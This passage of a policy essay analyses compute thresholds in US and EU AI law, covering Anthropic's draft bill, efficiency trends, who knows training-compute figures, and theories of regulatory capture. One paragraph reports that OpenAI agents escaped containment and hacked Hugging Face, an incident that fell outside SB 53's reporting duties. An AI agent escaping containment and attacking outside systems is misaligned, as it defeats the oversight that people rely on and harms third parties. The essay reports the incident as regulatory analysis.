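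Sacks's objection is weaker if the leaked bill kept the financial conditions, and the spokesperson's statement that the bill represented the June framework suggests that it did. In that case, Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley would hold only if a very large number of companies came to earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on AI research. His case would be much stronger if the bill omitted the conditions or applied some duties without them.

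#### Two meanings of a frontier threshold

Sacks and Anthropic may also disagree about whether a compute threshold should cover a fixed level of capability or only the most advanced models of the day, much as MIRI and Mozilla did in their comments on the BIS rule. The first aim requires lowering the threshold over time, and the second requires raising it.

At MIRI's estimated rate of efficiency gains, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 1047 was vetoed in September 2024 would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 by October 2026, which is close to Anthropic's proposal.

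By contrast, if the threshold had kept the same distance from the frontier that 10^26 had in September 2024, it would have risen to about 1.7 × 10^27 at Heim and Koessler's estimated growth rate for training compute. That is close to Sacks's idea of the frontier. Both growth rates are rough and may have changed, but this aim would still raise the threshold and the other would lower it.

The fixed-capability approach seems more appropriate for a rule about biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model does not become less able to help an attacker when a better one exists, although defences may improve in the meantime. But under this approach the rule will cover more developers every year, as Sacks predicted. The financial conditions limit costs for small firms but leave some capable models uncovered.

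#### Safety advocates' objections

AI safety advocates criticised other parts of the draft. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) had introduced in July 2026. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's version was weaker in two main ways.

First, evaluators could certify themselves, without any licence or government standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Second, the government would find it hard to block a model, because the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a court that owed no deference to it or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan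 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim says that Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

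In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

Sacks objected that the bill would cover too many developers, while safety advocates objected that it would let the government do too little about a dangerous model. A bill can have both faults, so criticism from both sides is not evidence that Anthropic had found a sensible middle position.

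#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. He wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended court review as a protection against abuse of the blocking power. He wrote that the risk threshold came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it.

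Mowshowitz was not satisfied and argued that the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it, because some AI failures could be irreversible. He thought Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

In his December post in 凤凰网, Amodei conceded more, admitting that the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft because he did not see it as a major push to pass a bill. He now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported him saying that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

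Amodei still preferred that blocking require a formal process, such as going to court, rather than be left to an agency's unlimited discretion. He argued that agencies with arbitrary power often face no pressure to be rigorous and may end up approving more, while those that must justify their decisions tend to be stricter. This is plausible, but his post gives no examples of either kind of agency.

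Anthropic responded much more to safety advocates than to Sacks. Amodei's post does not defend 10^25 or discuss the cost to startups. He did reject the general charge of regulatory capture, writing that capture is real in some industries but that it makes little sense to apply the idea to AI, as critics do. Anthropic's most direct answer to Sacks is still the pair of financial conditions it had published in June.

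Critics influenced what Anthropic said about preemption. After advocates objected to the broad preemption language it had circulated, the company promised narrower language. No published text has changed yet, and Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative language again. Nothing in the replies indicates that Sacks changed Anthropic's view of the compute threshold.

### Divisions within industry

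The industry does not appear to have a single view on thresholds. Anthropic, a frontier developer, wanted a compute threshold one-tenth of the one the states had enacted. Sacks, an investor, considered that threshold far too low. Musk supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and some of those companies' employees asked the governor to sign it.

This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that frontier developers object to compute thresholds less than other businesses do. A lower compute threshold would cover more of Anthropic's smaller models, but the company would be regulated even under a higher one. One possible motive for a lower threshold is to raise competitors' costs, but Anthropic also wants to exempt companies below its financial thresholds, which limits how many competitors it could burden.

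A company's position on the threshold is also a poor guide to its position on the duties. Anthropic wanted to cover more models than the states did, but its draft made those models harder to block than safety advocates wanted. In 2024 it had supported SB 1047 only after legislators weakened enforcement. A survey limited to the 10^25 threshold would have placed Anthropic close to the strictest non-industry respondents, even though it was much further from them on blocking powers.

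Sacks is just as hard to classify. In October 2025, while he was a government official, he criticised Anthropic's role in state regulation. A year later, after leaving that post, he made a similar argument about startups. A study that sorted people by current employer would have counted the first statement as a non-industry view and the second as an industry one.

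## Technical evidence on compute, and who holds it

Newer evidence has strengthened the technical case made by the private-sector respondents who doubted compute thresholds in the OECD survey. Developers now train some highly capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in the three state laws. But this mostly shows that the threshold misses models it was meant to cover, which supports lowering it or adding another test as much as it supports abandoning compute.

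### The arguments for and against compute

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a series of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also use capable models more widely, so the consequences are greater when one fails.

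The link between compute and loss is well established. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it as a power law, which in its simplest form is

L = aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The constants depend on the training data and the algorithm, so a developer that improves either can reach the same loss with less compute.

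Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. They accept that better algorithms will let developers get more capability from less compute, but they expect this to happen gradually.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models trained on good data can outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after training can improve a model with little extra compute. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so a fixed threshold is likely to go out of date. Hooker preferred thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index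 that combines compute with other measures.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they think is mainly to decide which models to examine.

If compute is only a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. Later tests can clear a harmless model with some wasted effort, but there may be no requirement to test a dangerous model that the filter missed. So the main technical question is how many highly capable models fall below the threshold.

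### How much capability a FLOP buys

A single set of results from September 2026 supports both sides. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, trained a series of models with the same method and measured how well each predicted unseen code. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Model | Approximate training compute | Loss on unseen code |
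|---|---|---|
| Magic, smallest run | 10^21 FLOP | 0.246 |
| Magic, second run | 10^22 FLOP | 0.222 |
| Magic, third run | 10^23 FLOP | 0.202 |
| Magic, largest run | 10^24 FLOP | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | About 48 times Magic's third run | 0.202 |

More compute always lowered the loss within Magic's own series, as Heim and Koessler would expect. But Magic matched a leading open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with about one-fiftieth of the compute, which supports Hooker's argument.

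Magic's third run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and cost about $0.5 million. The largest run used ten times as much compute, about a sixth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and cost about $4 million. The resulting model outperformed every publicly available open base model on this kind of test. (A base model has finished only pretraining, the main run on a large body of text.) Those open models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and is therefore above the EU threshold. A threshold based on compute alone would subject the older, weaker model to scrutiny but not the newer one.

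These results measure how well models predict text, which is only indirectly related to danger. They also suggest that regulators could not correct for efficiency with a single multiplier, because Magic's advantage over DeepSeek's model was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Heim and Koessler think "effective compute", which adjusts a FLOP count for better algorithms, is a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

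Estimates of the long-run rate of improvement also differ. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. MIRI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

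The difference between these rates matters for where to put a threshold. At Patel and Han's rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 in December 2026, which is above the EU's threshold. At MIRI's rate, it would take about 4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Patel and Han's rate may be too low for frontier models, because their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Frontier developers also have unpublished methods, which a test of public methods cannot measure.

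Efficiency may not always improve gradually, either. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for the nonprofit evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

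The change could reflect better algorithms, more compute or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum thread, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to tell how much of the change came from efficiency.

### What a compute count leaves out

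After pretraining, developers make a model more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions, and other forms of post-training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

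Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count only pretraining compute is therefore outdated. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they wanted to leave it out because it used little compute and the known scaling laws described pretraining.

SB 53 counts post-training compute, which solves only part of the problem. The total will rise if a developer uses a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, but it will barely change if the developer finds a technique that uses 1% more compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would.

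Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a larger difference between jurisdictions. Suppose a developer uses a "teacher" model with 1 trillion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so this takes about 10^25 FLOP (2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12). Training a "student" model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 5 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12).

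SB 53's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not the generation of training data, so the student's total would probably be 1.5 × 10^24. In the EU, the total would be 1.15 × 10^25, above the threshold, unless the developer had made the generated data publicly accessible.

| Source of capability | Heim and Koessler's proposal | California SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
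| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not counted | Not mentioned | Counted, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Better data or algorithms | No adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment |
| Compute spent when the model runs | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

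The last row matters more now that models can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Two customers can get very different results from the same model, depending on how much they spend on running it. No training-compute threshold can capture this, because the spending happens after training and may come from someone other than the developer.

### Counts and forecasts of covered models

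The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026. Crowell & Moring counted a handful of these in July 2026, which suggests that growth has been no faster than Epoch AI expected, and possibly slower.

When SB 53 became law, the law firm Orrick expected its scope to grow, warning in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold. That may still happen, but efficiency gains have the opposite effect because they let developers improve their models without using more compute.

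Counts of models near a threshold are also less reliable than they look. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the counts rely on estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic showed that some of these estimates were far off.

### McCandlish's disclosure and Sacks's 10^27

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and some took considerably less. backslashN (2026) links to the posts in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

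Four days earlier, David Sacks had again objected to a 10^25 threshold. EconoTimes attributed the 10^27 figure for leading models to him only in a subheading and did not say which models the figure covered.

The two statements can both be true, since the one about Claude covers only "most" models. A few large ones could be above 10^26, and other companies' models may be even larger. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a larger model planned for 2027 might take 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, Sacks's figure is about three times too high for Fable 5 but roughly right for the 2027 model.

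McCandlish's post still weakens Sacks's argument that a 10^25 threshold would cover developers of much less capable systems. If models below 10^26 have advanced the frontier, they did so with less than 10 times the threshold's compute, not 100 times. But cheaper training makes Sacks's prediction that a 10^25 threshold will eventually cover many more companies more plausible.

McCandlish gave no total for any model, did not name the ones below 10^26, and did not explain how compute was counted. A model's total depends on whether it includes generating the training data, if the model was distilled, and the earlier training, if it was built on another model. Nesov suspects that some Claude models build on others in these ways.

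#### What it means for a 10^26 threshold

If Anthropic has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26 FLOP, the company is still subject to SB 53, including its heavier duties. But some duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release, apply only to models above that threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases therefore seem not to require such a report, even though some advanced the state of the art.

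A company that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would not count as a frontier developer in any of the three states, however capable its models were. The EU's lower threshold would still cover some of those models. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk there.

McCandlish gave an example of what a 10^26 threshold can miss. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *"클로드, 생각보다 훨씬 적은 칩으로 학습"* (진, 2026) also reported that a state review had found security breaches by capable experimental models that went unreported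 because the models were below the compute threshold. However, that article wrongly gives the EU threshold as 10^26.

Compute may not be the whole explanation, because most kinds of incident count under SB 53 only if they cause serious harm. If the Hugging Face hack caused no serious harm, it could have gone unreported even under a 10^25 threshold. Covering such incidents would then require both a lower compute threshold and a broader definition of an incident.

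McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figures had a competitive downside. He also expected a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He can't be sure, since he doesn't know their training compute.

### Who knows what

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute with the 6ND formula. For closed models, outsiders usually have to start from the hardware:

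C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The training run would therefore use about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit or 1.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit. An outsider who knew all of these details except the number format could not tell whether training had used more than 10^26 operations.

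Nesov's estimates show how large the error can be. Before McCandlish's post, he guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Afterwards he considered a total of about a quarter of that, and changed his assumptions about number format, utilisation and model size to fit.

Company statements help, but they can be vague. In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Outsiders could easily have inferred from this that most 2026 models would exceed 10^26.

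| Fact | What the developer knows | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of an open model | The total | A close estimate, if the developer publishes the model's size and data |
| Training compute of a closed model | The total for its own models, but not for competitors' | An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of three or four |
| Split between pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | The split for its own models | Very little |
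| Efficiency of training methods | Its own methods and public ones | Public methods only |
| Number of AI chips in use | Its own | A range |
| Capabilities of an unreleased model | Results of its own tests | Only what the developer shares |
| Capabilities of the next generation | Forecasts | Weaker forecasts |
| Probability that a model will cause severe harm | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |

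Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that between 12 million and 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the total. Their share doesn't show how much compute went into any one model, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

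Cloud providers are a partial exception to the split in the table, because they can measure a customer's compute use. They would still need the developer's help to separate one training run from the other work on the same chips.

Companies' advantage on the last two rows is smaller than it might seem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Heim and Koessler also describe high uncertainty about the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute. Knowing its own FLOP totals therefore gives a company little special authority on how much risk society should accept at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

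*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to get evidence from companies that hold much of the technical expertise. But the states don't routinely require companies to report training compute, as the EU does, so California had no regular way to learn what McCandlish disclosed. The European Commission should already have training compute estimates for any Claude model above 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic sells in the EU, because providers must include them in their notices.

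When California reviews its definitions, the statute directs it to aim for ones that outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Outsiders currently can't reliably verify which closed models near 10^26 operations exceed the threshold.

### Doubts about capability tests

In the OECD survey, respondents outside the private sector were more worried than private-sector respondents about the limits of capability evaluations, and recent evidence supports their concern. METR tests public models for abilities relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In general, tests become less useful once models pass nearly every task, because the scores can no longer show how much better the next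 model is. Lorica likewise notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The private sector's greater confidence could still have some basis. Developers can test a model before release, for longer and with fewer restrictions than most outsiders, and they see how their own staff use it. But the survey's private-sector group came from business in general, and probably few of its members had such access.

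Tests can also show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. Completing a dangerous task is direct evidence that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have been given the wrong instructions or tools, or too little time. A capability threshold could catch a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that the state laws don't cover. Compute's main advantage remains that, unlike a test, it can provide notice before training.

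OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed pretraining loss as another measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms and data, which a FLOP count misses. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

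Loss would also be difficult to write into law. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. A regulator would need access to each base model and a common test set that developers had not trained on.

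## How interests and private information could produce the gap

The surveys show that people in industry support early notice to public authorities less strongly than others do, but they don't show why. Companies may want to avoid costs, protect secrets or gain an advantage over competitors. They may also know something that outsiders don't, or attract employees who already prefer lighter rules. Experts outside industry have interests too, and the gap alone doesn't show which group is further from the best rule.

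### Costs and secrets

Companies pay to comply with a rule, and most commenters don't. If cost explains the gap, companies should object more to rules that require more work, and companies certain to be covered should care more about the duties than the threshold. In their comments on the 2024 BIS reporting rule, the trade associations accepted the 10^26 threshold and asked for fewer reports, which fits this explanation.

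Cost is a weaker explanation for frontier developers, which could pay for ten times the hours that BIS estimated. Smaller firms have more reason to worry. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from other industries. Established drug companies can bear the cost of US drug approval far better than small innovators can, and the cost of the 2010 US banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell. The heavier burden on smaller firms could explain why the OECD's private-sector respondents were more doubtful about compute thresholds than staff at frontier developers had been in 2023.

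Notification of a planned training run can also reveal secrets, such as when a company's next model might arrive and how much it is spending. If secrecy were the main motive, companies would object most to advance notice, ask for strong confidentiality and refuse to show their models to competitors. Companies do the first two. Contrary to the third prediction, the lab staff whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were more open than others to scrutiny by rival labs, although their employers may care more about secrecy than they do.

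### Competitors and allies

A company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $5 to a small competitor's, and the market price rises by $3. The large company then earns $2 more per unit, and the small one earns $2 less.

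This theory predicts that large developers will favour broad, demanding rules and resist exemptions for small firms. Anthropic's proposal for a 10^25 threshold fits the first prediction but not the second, because its revenue and spending conditions would exempt most startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although they could have borne its costs more easily than almost any other company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

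*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found little concern about this motive among the AI policy experts interviewed. Only three of 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. One expert said developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Both arguments are weaker now that AI products have found paying customers and Magic has trained a strong coding model for about $4 million.

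A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. This motive would explain why companies that already have safety frameworks and risk assessments support them. It is hard to tell apart from sincere support, because a company that believes in a practice will also have adopted it early.

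Companies can also find allies with different motives. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. The theory predicts that a bill will do best when it has both kinds of supporter.

SB 1047 partly fit this pattern. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk supported it, and so did Elon Musk, whose company competed with OpenAI. But its opponents were also a mixed alliance of investors, large developers and academics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that industry lobbyists can use alarm about a new technology to bend the resulting rules. The theory can't be used to identify which supporters are sincere, and one company can be both sincere and self-interested. Yandle himself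 called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. An essay in ProMarket treats this line as an overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the article is now closely identified with the idea.

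Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. On this definition, a difference of opinion is not capture, and neither is a company's success in getting a good rule adopted. Capture theory is difficult to test on thresholds. Stigler's version predicts that established companies will want strict rules that keep others out, while newer versions, including the one Wei and colleagues use, also cover companies that weaken rules. A critic who doesn't specify the version in advance could describe support for a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^27 as attempted capture.

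Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about weak rules or none. One described companies trying to raise the EU's compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The interviews most often identified these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
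| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics, through funding and access to computing | 10 |
| Managing information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before most of the bills discussed earlier. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews give outsiders' views of industry's influence.

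A later study of a larger set of documents, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The most common type was "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The counts measure how often the press reported such behaviour, so they can't establish that the claim was false or that it changed a rule.

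*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It found little sign that they do. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from trade associations contained about 1.7 times as many, and those from government bodies, civil society and universities contained 2.1 to 2.4 times as many.

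Citations are a limited test of information capture because a company's most valuable information is unpublished, so it can't be cited. Commenters may also rely on their own authority, as the trade associations did when they disputed BIS's estimate of the hours needed.

Successful regulatory capture could narrow the gap. If regulators adopted industry's views, officials' answers would move closer to those of companies and further from those of academics. The OECD survey can't show whether this has happened, because its published comparison combined officials with academics and civil society.

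### Knowledge and choice of employer

People in industry might favour lighter rules because they understand the technology better. If so, the gap should be largest on technical questions, and the best-informed employees should differ most from outsiders. The OECD's private-sector respondents were less worried about the limitations of model evaluations, though probably few of them had special access to frontier models. The 2023 lab staff were closer to such models, but they mostly supported registering large training runs with the state.

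Better knowledge doesn't always support lighter rules, either. McCandlish's disclosure about the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, strengthened the case for a lower threshold. Knowledge is also a poor explanation for the notification gap, because the less a regulator knows compared with companies, the more it gains from being notified.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the companies best placed to observe problems in deployed AI also have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. They found that only 4% of AI companies' safety and reliability papers dealt with high-stakes uses and business risks, such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation. But the figure for leading universities was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't fully explain the neglect, and universities may have lacked the data.

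The gap could also exist before anyone starts work. Someone who thinks AI regulation is premature is more likely to join a startup than a regulator. Employers also choose whom to hire, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their minds. A policy brief from Mila, a Montreal AI research institute, reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, and those who accept the lower salary may believe more strongly in public oversight.

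Selection can also narrow the gap. People who worry about catastrophic risk may join a frontier developer's safety team because they can do more about it there. The 2023 survey recruited mainly people with expertise in safety and governance, which may be one reason lab staff supported so many restrictions on their own employers.

If self-interest produces the gap, people's opinions should change when they change jobs, whereas under selection they should stay the same. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. This looks more like self-interest than selection, but it is one case, and he may have had other reasons.

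### The interests of non-industry experts

A notification rule gives an agency information, work and a reason to ask for more staff. Yandle argued that regulators also try to minimise their mistakes, enforcement work and trouble with legislators. Simple, uniform rules reduce the first two. Officials might therefore like a compute threshold because it is easy to administer, even if a more complicated test would identify dangerous models better.

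The effect of officials' career interests is less predictable. Yandle suggested that agency lawyers and economists will bring more cases against an industry if doing so raises their lifetime earnings. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. An official might therefore favour complicated rules that make their expertise valuable, or lenient ones that please a future employer.

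Nonprofits depend on funders, so a group that raises money to prevent AI catastrophes could lose support if it concluded that the risk is small, as could a group funded by technology companies if it concluded that the companies need strict supervision. Strauss and colleagues, who work at a nonprofit research council and a university, disclose funding from three foundations and recommend that outside researchers get more access to companies' data. The recommendation may be right, but it would also benefit researchers like them. Academics can have interests on either side, since many want company data and some depend on company funding or computing.

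Other professions have commercial reasons to restrict AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups whose income AI may threaten, and warns that they could try to influence a central regulator. Many of these people would appear in a survey as non-industry, or as private-sector respondents who favour strict rules.

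Outsiders also don't pay for compliance, so they have little reason to ask whether an annual report would do as well as a quarterly one. Companies have a reason to give too little weight to the harm from a catastrophe, because most of it would fall on other people. These incentives would tend to make companies' preferred thresholds too high and outsiders' too low.

Both sides commonly rely on their own evidence. Tran and colleagues found that about half of business comments cited the organisation's own material, and they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. 38 organisations, including companies, universities, trade associations and civil-society groups, produced 55% of all such citations.

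### How bias limits useful advice

Regulators need advice from experts even when those experts have interests of their own. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled how much an informed but biased adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker. In their model, the adviser can convey only a rough range, which widens as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose the best compute threshold lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with every point on a log scale equally likely. Let t run from 0 to 1, so that

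best threshold = 10^(25 + 2t)

The adviser knows t and the regulator does not. The regulator chooses a threshold y on the same scale and wants it to equal t, while the adviser wants it to equal t + b, where b is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and its preferred threshold. With b = 0.1, the adviser always wants a threshold about 1.6 times the best one.

The regulator can't rely on an exact number from the adviser. If the regulator believed the number, the adviser would add 0.1 to the true value, and if the regulator subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the adviser would add 0.2.

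A choice between "low" and "high" can work. Let the adviser say "low" when t is below a cutoff c and "high" when it is above. An economics lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare derives the cutoff in three steps:

1. After "low", the regulator knows only that t is between 0 and c, so it chooses the midpoint, c/2. After "high", it chooses (c + 1)/2.
2. When t is exactly c, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise it would want to send the wrong message for some values of t near the cutoff.
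3. The adviser is indifferent when its preferred threshold, c + b, is halfway between the regulator's two choices.

This gives

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

and therefore

c = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3

| Adviser's message | Range of the best threshold | What the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
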